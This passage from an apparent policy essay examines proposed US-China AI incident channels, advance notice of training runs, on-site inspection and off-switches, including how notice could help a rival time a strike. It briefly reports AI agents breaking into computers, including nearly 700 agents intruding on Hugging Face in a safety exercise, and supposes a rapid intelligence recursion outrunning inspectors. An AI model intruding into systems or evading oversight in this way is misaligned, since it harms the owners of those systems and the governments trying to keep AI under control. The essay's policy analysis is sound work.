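By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The governments had not publicly settled what counted as an incident or who would staff the channel on each side. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash.

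In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects one trigger for the channel to be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both countries' leaders.

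A channel of this kind would help with the intruder in the data centre. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure today, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. But the suggested triggers do not include the start of a large training run, so the channel as described would do little for a government that feared a dash.

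A government can also report only what it knows. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, according to the Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo. The US agency that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Triolo, too, thinks the United States and China need domestic reporting rules first, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

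Neither side announced a major breakthrough at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, though the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The article also described new American export curbs days before the meeting. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or dates. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

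### Whether warning would help an attacker

Kuznetsov's 1958 charge applies directly to AI. A government notified of a rival's run learns where the project is and when it will be most vulnerable. Iranian officials made a similar complaint about inspectors at their bombed nuclear sites.

Notice would mainly reveal the date a run will end, because the largest sites are already visible from space. In the earlier example, a government that knew only that a run would end between day 100 and day 140 did best to strike on day 100, causing an expected delay of 465 days. If it knew that the run would end on day 120, it could strike on day 119 and cause a delay of 484 days. Knowing the date makes the strike about 4 per cent more damaging, but it also gives the two governments 19 more days to avoid one. This trade-off is good for both sides if the attacker might still change its mind, but if it has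 already decided to strike, notice only helps it choose the best day.

An owner that feared such an attacker would be tempted to announce a later date than the true one. Devices that recorded how much computation the site had done would make the lie harder to keep up, since the rival could see the run getting ahead of the announced schedule.

The objection is much stronger for what inspectors see inside a site. The layout of the power and cooling equipment would help an attacker but give almost no evidence of whether the owner was making a dash. The location of any copies of a partly trained model would help an attacker even more. An agreement should leave both out of any notice and let the joint secretariat report only whether a site's use matched its declaration. Daley's warning still holds, because a government that receives a one-word answer has to trust the people who gave it.

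The arrangements would leave very different amounts of time for talks. Advance notice with on-site checks could leave weeks or months. An off-switch could add time at the end of a run, when a government has the least. A hotline works within hours, which is enough to explain an intrusion or a failed run if the officials who answer know what happened. Red lines and pledges create time only if they oblige a government to consult before it acts.

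Very fast progress would defeat most of these arrangements. If an intelligence recursion took only days, as some people find plausible, an inspector who arrived 36 hours after a request could find it half finished. The owner might also run it as many small experiments, none large enough to declare. Only an off-switch that already covered such experiments could stop it in time, and companies would have to accept interruptions to their everyday research.
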